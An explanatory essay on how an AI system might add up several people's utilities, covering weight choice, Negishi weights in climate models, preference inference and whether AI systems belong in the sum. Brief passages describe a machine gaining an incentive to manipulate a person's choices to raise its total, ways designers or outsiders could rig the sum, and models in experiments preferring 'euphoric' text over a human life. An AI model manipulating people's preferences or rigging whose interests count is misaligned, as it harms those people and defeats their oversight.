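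Pivato and Tchouante's solution is to separate the two questions. They treat whose interests count, and by how much, as an ethical question and the chance of a red tint as a question about evidence, and they see no reason why one theorem should answer both. They apply the Pareto premise only to events about which almost everyone must agree, however much their other beliefs differ, such as the value of a late digit in the decimal expansion of an unknown quantity. People with very different but smooth beliefs about the quantity will all give each value of its hundredth digit a chance of very nearly 10 per cent. Applying the premise to gambles on such events is enough to establish a weighted sum of utilities, and it does not restrict what the collective should believe about anything else. A machine could then take its weights from an ethical judgement and its probabilities from the best available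 evidence.

Critch's answer has some force against Mongin's objection because he had a different purpose. He wanted rival parties to build one machine together rather than two that compete. If the shared robot acts on its own view of the camera, Alice expects 20 from it instead of 27, and she may decide that she would do better with a robot of her own. Mongin's objection would not change her mind, but evidence might. If the robot could convince both owners, before they settled on a policy, that the chance of red is 50 per cent, each would expect 15 from the bet and both would ask for the split.

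## How far can the choice of weights change what the sum recommends?

Harsanyi's theorem implies that the machine should maximise a weighted sum, but it doesn't fix the weights. Doubling Ben's weight was enough to change the machine's choice from P to Q. We can use simple geometry to work out which options win under some weights and which never do.

### Options as points

Each option is a point on a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. P is at (10, 1), Q at (0, 10), R at (10, 0) and S at (2, 6). A lottery between two options lies on the line that joins them, so a coin toss between P and Q is at (5, 5.5). Lotteries over all four options fill a four-sided area with the options at its corners. The upper right edge runs from Q to P, and S is at the lower left.

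Let w be Ann's share of the total weight, so that Ben's is 1 – w. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and a larger w makes the line steeper. Sliding the line up and to the right without changing its slope raises the total, so the best option is the last point the line touches before it leaves the area. Mathematicians call the line in that final position a supporting line.

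P scores 1 + 9w and Q scores 10 – 10w, so P scores higher when w is above 9/19 (about 0.47) and Q when it is below. At exactly 9/19, the line runs along the edge between them, and P, Q and every lottery over the two tie at about 5.26. Equal weights put w at 0.5, so moving 3 per cent of the total weight from Ann to Ben changes the machine's choice from P to Q.

R scores 10w, which is less than P's score unless w is 1. At that weight, Ben's utility counts for nothing and R only ties with P.

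Suppose option P gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 1, Q gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and S gives Ann 2 and Ben 6. If Ann's utility has weight w and Ben's has weight 1 – w, S scores 6 – 4w. It beats P only when w is below 5/13 and beats Q only when w is above 2/3, so no choice of w makes the sum recommend S. This is because a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of P and an 80 per cent chance of Q gives Ann an expected utility of 2 and Ben 8.2, which is as good as S for Ann and better for Ben. The lottery's score is a weighted average of the scores of P and Q, so at least one of them must score as high as the lottery does.

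### Critch's lemma

Critch states the general result as Lemma 3 of his paper on machines with two owners. A policy here is a complete plan that specifies what the machine will do after each possible series of observations. The lemma says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, for which the policy maximises

w₁ × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × E₂[u₂]

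where each expected utility uses that owner's own beliefs.

The proof assumes that the machine can use a random number drawn at the start to choose between policies. The points it can reach then form an area without dents, as in the example. If a policy has the highest weighted sum, no other policy can be better for both owners, because such a policy would have a higher sum. Conversely, if no other policy is better for both owners, the machine can't reach any point above and to the right of this policy's point. Since the reachable area has no dents, a straight line through the point can separate it from that empty region. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the empty region, so the weights that correspond to its slope are never negative.

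Critch uses the weak definition of Pareto optimality, which rules out a policy only if another is better for *both* owners. R passes because no policy gives Ann more than 10. This is why the lemma has to allow weights of zero. Under the stricter definition used so far, P dominates R, but a machine with w = 1 could still pick R in a tie.

Requiring every weight to be positive removes such cases. In *Fractional Pareto-Optimality in Multiwinner Voting*, Becker, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a committee, which includes choosing a single option as a committee of one. Their Theorem 4, which rests on older results in optimisation, shows that an option wins under some set of positive weights exactly when no other option or lottery dominates it in the strict sense.

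The match is less exact when the options vary continuously. If the edge of the area is a smooth curve, as it might be when Ann and Ben divide some resource, Ann's best point may be undominated and yet win only when Ben's weight is zero. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, solve this by maximising in rounds. The first round may ignore some agents, each later round chooses among the options that are still tied, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. They prove that the outcomes of such procedures are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. A machine that maximises Ann's utility first and uses Ben's to break ties will choose P and never R.

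### Compromises that no weights select

S is the least unequal of the four options, and Rawls's rule would choose it. No weights make the sum rule choose S, which a designer might consider a fault in the rule. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI systems that combine several rewards into one weighted sum, since such a sum can miss some of the undominated trade-offs.

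If the machine cannot use lotteries, the complaint is correct, because none of the other three options dominates S and the sum rule still never picks it. If it can use lotteries, S is hard to defend. A 30 per cent chance of P and a 70 per cent chance of Q gives Ann an expected utility of 3 and Ben 7.3, so both would prefer it to S. One can still object that the lottery will leave one of them worse off than under S, since Ben gets only 1 if P comes up and Ann gets 0 if Q does. But anyone who objects on this ground must reject the Pareto premise for lotteries, as egalitarians do.

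S also does badly when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose the machine faces it ten times and utilities add up over the series. Choosing S every time gives Ann 20 and Ben 60, while choosing P twice and Q eight times gives Ann 20 and Ben 82. Becker and colleagues make a similar point about a public body that chooses which projects to fund from a short list. A selection may be undominated only because the proposals are large, and may become dominated once applicants split them into parts. They also prove that any rule that favours even distributions by maximising a strictly concave function of people's utilities will choose an option like S in some cases.

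Diamond complained that the sum rule can never rank a fair coin toss above both of its outcomes, and this also limits the bargains the rule can represent. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines one agent who wants at least 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants the same for staples. Each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and if they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Both would gain from a machine that tossed a fair coin between the two outcomes. But the toss lies on a flat edge of the set of achievable utilities, so the sum can at best rank it equal to the two outcomes.

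Another commenter suggests that the agents toss the coin themselves and then build a machine that serves the winner. Each agent would have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but the first commenter replies that the agents would then have chosen the compromise themselves, and the machine wouldn't represent their joint preference.

### What a weighted sum permits

Until someone fixes the weights, a sum rule with only positive weights excludes only options that another option or a lottery dominates. If Ben has 53 per cent of the weight, the machine picks Q, the worst outcome for Ann. Its designers can truthfully say that it maximises a weighted sum of both people's utilities, and they could say the same if Ben had 99.9 per cent.

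The designers can also choose the option they want first and then look for weights that make it win. Becker and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently check whether such weights exist and, if so, find them. They see this as an advantage, because the weights show how much influence each person has had on the result. However, because the designers can choose weights to fit an option they already want, the existence of such weights is a poor argument for that option.

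Once the weights are fixed, the sum rule restricts what the machine can do across several decisions. By choosing P over Q, the machine accepts a loss of 9 for Ben in return for a gain of 10 for Ann. If it later turns down a gain of 10 for Ann that would mean a loss of only 5 for Ben, no fixed positive weights are consistent with both choices, even though each might look reasonable by itself. Designers who want the sum rule to constrain the machine should therefore publish the weights in advance and use the same ones for every decision.

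### More agents, fewer exclusions

With only Ann and Ben, two of the four options can never win outright. Now add a third person, Cat, whose utilities are 0 for P, 4 for Q, 6 for R and 10 for S. These are the totals under four sets of weights, with the highest in bold:

| Weights for Ann, Ben and Cat | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1 | **110** | 104 | 106 | 90 |
| 1, 10, 1 | 20 | **104** | 16 | 72 |
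| 10, 1, 1 | 101 | 14 | **106** | 36 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 14 | 16 | **18** |

Every option now wins under some set of weights. P no longer dominates R, because Cat prefers R. S is Cat's favourite, and no lottery over the other options can give Cat as much utility as S does. In general, an option that is one agent's sole favourite wins if that agent's weight is large enough.

Adding an agent can make an undominated option dominated only if the existing agents were all indifferent between that option and another. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, prove that this never happens if nobody is indifferent between any two options, because an option that is better for everyone in the larger group must also be better for everyone in the smaller one. For example, Ann likes P and R equally, so R is undominated if only she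 counts, but adding Ben, who prefers P, makes R dominated.

If agents rank the options independently and at random, exclusions quickly become rare as agents are added. For any two options, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2 with two agents and halves with each further agent, as Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) explain in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* With ten agents it is 1 in 512. O'Neill's formula in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) gives the expected number of undominated options. With four options, that number is about 2.1 for two agents, 2.9 for three, 3.7 for five and 3.99 for ten.

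Having many options does little to ensure that some are dominated. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove that with n random options, dominated ones become rare once the number of agents passes about 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 agents for a million options. With 50 agents, one would have to search about a thousand sets of a million options each to find a single dominated option.

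These figures cover only cases in which one option dominates another. A lottery may still dominate some of the remaining options, so the sum rule excludes somewhat more options than are included in these figures. But with a fixed list of options, this difference also shrinks as agents are added, because each option becomes more likely to be somebody's favourite. If 20 agents rank four options at random, a given option has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being nobody's favourite.

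Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues compared O'Neill's formula with people's preferences over sushi, university courses, books, films and other things. The share of undominated options grew with the size of the group, but in most cases more slowly than the formula predicts, because real people's tastes overlap. Some films and some kinds of sushi, for example, are popular with nearly everyone. Conflict increases the share, since, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, one option is less likely to dominate another when the criteria conflict. A machine that serves a group of friends choosing a film may therefore be able to discard many options without any weights. One that serves millions of people with opposed interests will be able to discard few options this way, so nearly all of its decisions will depend on the weights.

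### Changing a unit changes a weight

Doubling Ben's utilities had the same effect as doubling his weight, and larger multipliers work the same way. If we multiply his utilities by 100, P moves to (10, 100), Q to (0, 1,000) and S to (2, 600), while R stays at (10, 0). This makes the picture 100 times as tall, but straight lines stay straight and the same options lie on the upper right edge, so P and Q are still the only ones that can win outright.

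The weight at which one option overtakes the other changes. P now wins only if Ann has more than 90/91 of the weight, or about 98.9 per cent. With equal weights, the change in Ben's numbers gives him as much influence as he would have had with his original numbers and 100/101 of the weight instead of 1/2.

Changing the weights can also reduce an agent's influence. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that the sum rule gives it everything. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, its author replies that one can multiply the monster's utility function by a small number so that it no longer behaves like a monster. The arithmetic is right, but the reply gives no reason for choosing one multiplier over another. Shrinking the monster's numbers corrects a mistake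 if they are large only because of the unit, but if the monster really does gain that much more than others, it gives the monster less weight than everyone else.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists have chosen weights to produce a result they wanted. They use integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate to find the emissions cuts that maximize total welfare. Some of these models divide the world into regions and add up the regions' utilities. They assume that everyone has the same utility function, which builds in interpersonal comparisons, and that extra consumption adds less utility the richer a person is.

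With equal weights, such a model raises the total by moving income from rich regions to poor ones, and continues until incomes are equal. Modellers considered this unrealistic and wanted advice about emissions in a world without large transfers. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes their solution:

1. They run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions.
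2. For each region and period, they calculate the marginal utility of consumption, meaning how much utility one more dollar per person would add.
3. They set each region's weight to 1 divided by that number.
4. They run the model again with these weights.

Suppose consumption per person is 50,000 dollars in one region and 5,000 in another, and utility is the logarithm of consumption, a common choice in these models. An extra dollar then adds ten times as much utility in the poor region, so the procedure gives the rich region ten times the weight. With these weights, an extra dollar adds the same amount to the sum in either region, so moving a dollar from the rich region to the poor one does not raise the sum.

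The weights are named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who used them for a different purpose. In 1960 he proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper points out that this gives the greatest weight to the people who least need goods and services.

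Stanton objects that the models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also accuses the modellers of "trying to have it both ways". They assume that a dollar matters less to the richer people of the future, which counts against expensive emissions cuts today, but they cancel that assumption when they compare regions in the same period. Most people who use the results don't know about this step because the modellers describe it in technical terms, such as equalising the shadow price of capital.

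Some modellers have been open about why they use the weights. Stanton quotes Keller and colleagues, who accepted in 2003 that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare. Without the weights, they wrote, climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, sets out two defences. The first is that the weighted sum is only a convenient way to calculate what competitive markets would do if they accounted properly for climate damage. William Nordhaus, who developed the widely used RICE model with Zili Yang, wrote in 2013 that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This is a good answer to the charge that modellers think rich people matter more, but it also means that nobody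 can take the "optimal" carbon price from such a model as a recommendation without a separate argument for the weights.

The second defence is that one can settle efficiency first and deal with fairness through transfers. Lang replies that the efficient level of emissions cuts depends on how wealth is distributed, because richer people will generally pay more to avoid damage. The level the model calculates is therefore efficient only if the transfers are not made.

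Negishi gave each agent one weight, but the RICE modellers recalculate the weights for every period. Lang cites work by Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling showing that this distorts the trade-off between present and future consumption, so the result is not Pareto efficient. The guarantee that a weighted sum never selects a dominated option applies only if the weights stay fixed over the whole plan.

Modellers can also avoid transfers without changing the weights. Lang keeps everyone's weight equal and does not let the model make transfers. In simulations with RICE, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 is then about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. If prices may differ between regions, rich countries pay more and poor ones less, and total emissions over time are 21 per cent lower. In theory, these changes could go in either direction. In the simulations, the uniform price is higher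 mainly because of Africa, which has the highest additional damages from emissions and the fastest population growth but counts for little under Negishi weights.

In a simplified diagram with a rich North and a poor South, Lang places the Negishi and equal-weight solutions on the same frontier of undominated outcomes, so the Pareto principle gives no reason to prefer either one. Lang compares the Negishi solution to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight solution roughly to "one person, one vote".

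## Whose utility functions go into the sum, and how are they found?

Once Cat joined Ann and Ben, any of the four options could win under some weights. Someone who can choose the new agent's utilities can change which option wins without changing the weights. Suppose we replace Cat with an agent that has a utility of 5 for S and 0 for each of the other options. With equal weights, the totals for P, Q, R and S become 11, 10, 10 and 13, so the machine picks S.

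Adding one agent with the right utility function can make the machine maximise any function of the outcomes. Let T be the current total for each outcome, and let V be any function that gives each outcome a number. If the added agent has a weight of 1 and the utility function V – T, the new total is T + (V – T) = V, so the machine maximises V. (The third agent above was built this way, with 11, 10, 10 and 13 as the values of V.) This also works when outcomes are uncertain, because the expected value of V – T is the expected value of V minus that of T.

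To make R win, we could choose 0, 0, 1 and 0 as V. The added agent then has utilities of –11, –10, –9 and –8. It likes S best, but it prefers R to P by 2 units, while Ann and Ben together prefer P to R by only 1.

None of this violates Harsanyi's premises, since an agent with the utility function V – T has consistent preferences over lotteries. A machine could therefore behave in any way that expected utility theory allows and still maximise an equally weighted sum of utilities. We can't infer anything about its behaviour from that description unless we know whose utilities are in the sum.

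Designers have to find or make an agent with suitable utilities, and a cap on how far apart one agent's utilities can lie would make this harder. P leads S by 3, so with a cap of 3, no single agent could put S ahead. Several agents together could, though, and digital minds may be easy to copy.

Removing agents can also change the result. Without Ben, P and R tie at 10, and without Ann, Q wins. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to rig such a sum. Designers can give standing only to their allies, or ask people loaded questions about their values. Once the system is running, outsiders can change what it adds up by changing the population. If an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, someone can make it follow their own values by killing everyone who disagrees with them. A membership rule therefore has to cover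 people whom someone has removed, as well as those who are present.

### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose only Ann and Ben are on the list. Ben's utilities came from his choices between lotteries, on the assumption that he chooses what he prefers. If he instead systematically chooses against his preferences, his utilities would be –1, –10, 0 and –6, and R would have the highest total, with 10 against 9 for P.

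This sounds silly, but Ben's behaviour cannot rule it out. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which serves as the utility function, and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

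For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short: take the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. Here are three readings of Ben that predict exactly the same choices:

| Reading of Ben | Ben's utilities for P, Q, R, S | Totals with Ann's | Machine picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what he prefers | 1, 10, 0, 6 | 11, 10, 10, 8 | P |
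| Chooses against his preferences | –1, –10, 0, –6 | 9, –10, 10, –4 | R |
| Wants nothing and acts from habit | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 10, 2 | P or R |

Even the ranking of P above R, which didn't depend on the units, required Ben to prefer P to R, and he doesn't under the second reading.

A machine that infers the wrong reward function from behaviour can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

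Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, the backwards Ben is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols. The Ben who acts from habit is probably simpler than either, since describing him takes little more than a list of what he does.

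A realistic account that separates people's preferences from their errors has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, which the account would also need to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed reading is about as simple as the original in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture, with support from examples like this one, that the realistic reading is more complex than the degenerate ones.

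The zero and unit of a reward function are arbitrary. This is harmless for a machine that serves one person, but both choices cause problems for a machine that adds several people's utilities.

### Ways to separate them

People attribute preferences and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree on these attributions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

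Methods for inferring people's utilities usually assume that people do what best satisfies their own preferences, apart from random mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that infer preferences this way, one in economics and one in machine learning. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is enough to reject the backwards Ben, and it seems reasonable for drivers on familiar roads. It works less well when people make systematic mistakes. For example, if someone with a toothache puts off the dentist for years, a method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that they have a lasting preference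 for keeping the toothache.

Researchers can also study people on tasks with known goals. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from such tasks how behaviour relates to reward, then applying the result elsewhere. Earlier researchers estimated how skilled drivers were by assuming that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. This approach can reveal people's systematic errors, but somebody still has to say what the goal was, and the errors have to carry over to other tasks.

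Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. This could mean that she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or that she wants to please him by losing and has judged from his confidence that she will. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it computes its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" stands for the cards, which is harder to establish for a human brain because it has no labels.

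The size of a preference can be hard to recover from choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options with limited attention. In a simple case of the model, the log-odds of choosing the better option equal the person's attention multiplied by the difference in value. If Ben picks the better option 55 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 0.2. He may be paying full attention (1) to a difference of 0.2, or hardly any (0.02) to a difference of 10. His choices look the same in both cases, but the second difference would add 50 times as much to a total. Xing found that response times in a set of perceptual comparisons carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Such data would help a machine that had access to them, but it would also need an assumption about how response times relate to value.

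These methods all assume that there are preferences to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) disputes this, arguing that preferences are products of social life and not fixed causes of behaviour. Someone who moves from rock to electronic music may have no constant utility function that explains both periods. If this is right, the machine's designers have to choose which of a person's changing preferences to count, and they cannot settle that choice by measuring preferences better.

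A machine that can influence people can also raise the total by changing their choices. Suppose it can persuade Ben to choose as if P were worth 100 to him. If it treats his new choices as evidence of what he wants, P scores 110. Even if it estimates only a 20 per cent chance that they reflect his real preferences, P scores 10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 30.8, so persuading him still looks worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that a machine uncertain about a person's reward function can have this incentive, and that the incentive is stronger when the person is not fully rational.

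### Counting every physical structure

Oesterheld's formalisation of preference utilitarianism answers both questions, who counts and what they want, with a single formula. In the toy universe of his cellular automaton, the calculation has five steps:

1. Take any finite set of cells at any time step. The pattern of values on those cells is a structure, and every structure counts. In a world like ours, this would include people, stones and half a person plus a stone.
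2. Consider every possible utility function u. Each one gives a number to a complete history of the world.
3. For each structure s and each u, use Bayes' rule to find the probability that u is the structure's goal: P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).
4. Calculate the structure's welfare in a history h by averaging over the utility functions: Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h).
5. Add up the welfare of all structures at all time steps. The best history is the one with the highest total.

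A clump of cells has no hidden intention, so Oesterheld asks what goal somebody might have chosen it to serve. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational entity trying to maximise u would have picked this structure. P(u), the prior, is how plausible u is as a goal before we look at the structure. He suggests setting this prior with a formal version of Occam's razor that favours utility functions with short descriptions.

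In an invented example, a patch of 20 cells, each on or off, has 1,048,576 possible patterns, one of which repairs a nearby block whenever something damages it. The only two hypotheses are that this pattern's goal is to keep the block intact, with a prior of 1 per cent, and that it has no goal, with a prior of 99 per cent. An entity that wanted the block intact would pick this pattern once in 100 times, and one that wanted nothing would pick all patterns equally often. Multiplying each prior by the chance of picking this pattern gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the first hypothesis and 0.99 / 1,048,576, or about 0.00000094, for the second. Dividing each result by their sum gives a 99 per cent probability that the repairing pattern has the goal.

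An entity that wanted the block intact would pick an idle pattern only once in 10 million times, so the same calculation gives such a pattern a probability of about 0.1 per cent of having that goal. The prior matters just as much. If the goal were so complicated that its prior was one in a billion, even the repairing pattern would almost certainly count as having no goal.

The likelihood also keeps the formula from treating whatever happens around a structure as that structure's goal. For example, disorder increases in almost any environment, so an entity that wanted more disorder would have little reason to pick one structure over another. The formula therefore gives little weight to disorder as the goal of any structure.

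Meaningless structures are meant not to affect comparisons between histories, because most of their probability goes to constant utility functions, which give every history the same number. But the constants cancel only if they appear in both histories. If one history has a person where the other has an idle patch, we end up comparing the person's utility with the patch's constant, so the result depends on which constants the prior makes likely.

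Idle patterns do not drop out completely either. If an intact block is worth 10 and a broken one 0, the repairing pattern adds about 9.9 to the total when the block survives, and each idle pattern adds about 0.01. Fewer than a thousand idle patterns therefore add as much as the repairing one. If idle patterns favoured a broken block just as slightly, enough of them could outweigh it. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories in this way. He could not check whether they do, because the formula cannot be computed, even for a simulated automaton.

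The sum also counts overlapping structures separately. Every non-empty set of cells within a 20-cell structure is itself a structure, so these cells produce more than a million entries. A structure that persists is entered again at every time step. The formula may therefore give large and long-lived agents more influence, even though it has no explicit weights.

Oesterheld's method avoids the backwards reading of Ben by assuming that he is approximately rational, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann think necessary. A preference for simple utility functions would not have been enough. But assuming approximate rationality also means that Ben's systematic mistakes may count as things he wants.

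### Humans, sentient beings or anything with a goal

Most designers would start from a much shorter list of whose utilities count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers have to draw up this list themselves and cannot have the machine derive it from society's values, because finding those values requires first deciding who belongs to society. Democracies had the same difficulty, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

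The narrowest common position is that humans count. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes that AI systems learn human values statistically, and wants developers of advanced AI to represent the interests of all future humans. Humans are a convenient group because they can answer questions and their choices are at least partly understood. But designers must still decide which humans to include. Baum notes that about a quarter of living humans are under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Leaving children out may matter little if their parents are included, because parents care about them. People care much less about distant generations, so if those generations are left out, their interests may get very little weight through the utilities of people who are included.

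Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. In one study, energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on the car's programming. Passengers gain from speed, while people outside the car bear most of the environmental costs. A car that adds up only its passengers' utilities will therefore drive faster than it would if it also counted everyone else's.

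A wider position, sentientism, counts every being whose experiences can feel good or bad. Its defenders reason that if nothing feels good or bad to a being, our actions cannot affect it for better or worse. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes this view but notes that others dispute it. David Chalmers, for instance, thinks that a being with consciousness but no pleasant or unpleasant feelings would still deserve moral consideration. Sentientism includes many animals, and a machine would have to infer their preferences without asking them. It also fits a sum of wellbeing better than a sum of preferences. If a being counts because it can suffer, we need a separate reason to give weight to its preferences about things it will never experience.

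The widest position counts anything with goals. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports the view that satisfied desires or robust agency might matter morally without conscious experience. Oesterheld goes this far for a practical reason, because properties such as life, personhood and consciousness are very hard to define in physical terms with a sharp boundary, while goal-directedness comes in degrees. The position is natural for someone who thinks preferences matter whoever has them. But a thermostat acts as if its goal were to keep the room at 20 degrees, and anyone who finds it absurd to count the thermostat needs a further condition, perhaps sentience or a minimum level of sophistication.

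Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend personhood as another criterion. Following Rawls, they hold that a person is a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that an AI system could have both without being sentient. They doubt that any current system has both. They also deny that what we owe to persons comes down to promoting good feelings and preventing bad ones, so a utilitarian could not accommodate their view just by including artificial persons in the sum. On their account, a person can make claims of its own, which a sum of wellbeing might override.

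### AI systems as candidates

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds no clear evidence that settles whether large language models can be better or worse off. One way to handle the uncertainty is to multiply an agent's utilities by the probability that they belong in the sum. Suppose the third agent, with a utility of 5 for S and 0 for everything else, is an AI system whose utilities belong in the sum with probability p. S then scores 8 + 5p and beats P's 11 if p is above 0.6.

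McClelland doubts that anyone can estimate such a probability with confidence, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and no agreement on whether a machine could be conscious. The same doubt affects a common precautionary rule, which calls for inexpensive protections once the probability of sentience passes a threshold. He suggests asking whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. We don't need to decide whether sharks are conscious to conclude that they don't experience colour, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Similarly, we could leave an AI system off a sentientist's list if it had no states of the right kind. If it had them, we would still need to know p.

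Researchers have begun to measure AI systems' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world and asked which they preferred. They repeated each question with the order of the options swapped, then fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model's preferences would need this sort of consistency for a machine to include its utilities in the sum.

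A different test gave much weaker results. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as deletion or reduced computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. A model that cared about these consequences should give up points once the stakes were high enough. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed a coherent one. So a model may rank states of the world consistently and still show no stable concern about what happens to itself. A preference utilitarian could count the consistent rankings alone, but someone who cares about wellbeing would want evidence of that concern.

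In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment. The two correlated reliably, though more in some models than in others, and the models' answers shifted when the researchers varied the prompts. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports several measures of "functional wellbeing", meaning how far a model behaves as if things are going well or badly for it. These measures agree more in larger models and share a zero point between good and bad experiences. Creative work scores +1.32, and a user's attempt to make the model break its rules scores −1.63. A zero point would help a machine decide whether to create more such agents, since the sum then depends on where their zero lies. The researchers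 say today's systems are not necessarily conscious.

The researchers also optimised text and images to be as attractive to a model as possible, and called the results euphorics. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. A machine that took those choices at face value would have to treat the text as worth more to the model than the life.

Unlike the other candidates, AI systems have preferences that their designers can largely choose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Someone who wanted the sum to favour S could try to train a model to prefer S strongly and then argue that the model deserves to count. In that case, somebody would have built the agent with the utility function V – T for this purpose. A membership rule that admits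 AI systems needs to deal with this case, for example by fixing the list of members before anyone knows which options the machine will face.

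## Is there a fact about how one agent's utility compares with another's?

A machine with a settled list of agents and a utility function for each still needs the size of a unit of Ann's utility relative to a unit of Ben's before it can add them. Doubling Ben's numbers changed the machine's choice from P to Q. Both sets of numbers fit Ann's and Ben's choices equally well, so if one set is right, something other than those choices must make it right.

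### The sceptical case

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can learn by introspection what is going on in another person's mind. He concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Arrow went further in 1951 and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". List (2002) quotes both in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* and asks whether better evidence could answer their objections.

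List asks whether we could compare people's utilities if we had more evidence than any real observer would have. Even if we knew how each person ranks all lotteries, we could still choose the zero and unit of each person's utility scale separately, so he adds records of facial expressions, heartbeat, neural activity and how readily someone picks one option over another. If Ann and Ben matched on all of these, the evidence would fit both the natural hypothesis that they have the same utilities and the hypothesis that Ben feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann.

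List concludes that the evidence underdetermines comparisons of utility, meaning that it fits several incompatible ones. This doesn't imply that there is no fact of the matter or that comparison is impossible. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a foreign speaker who assents to "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker's behaviour could settle which. People translate anyway, because they share linguistic conventions. Similarly, List argues, we can compare utilities without being arbitrary if we make an assumption that goes beyond the evidence, either that certain situations are ethically equivalent for everyone or that some observable sign has a fixed link to utility.

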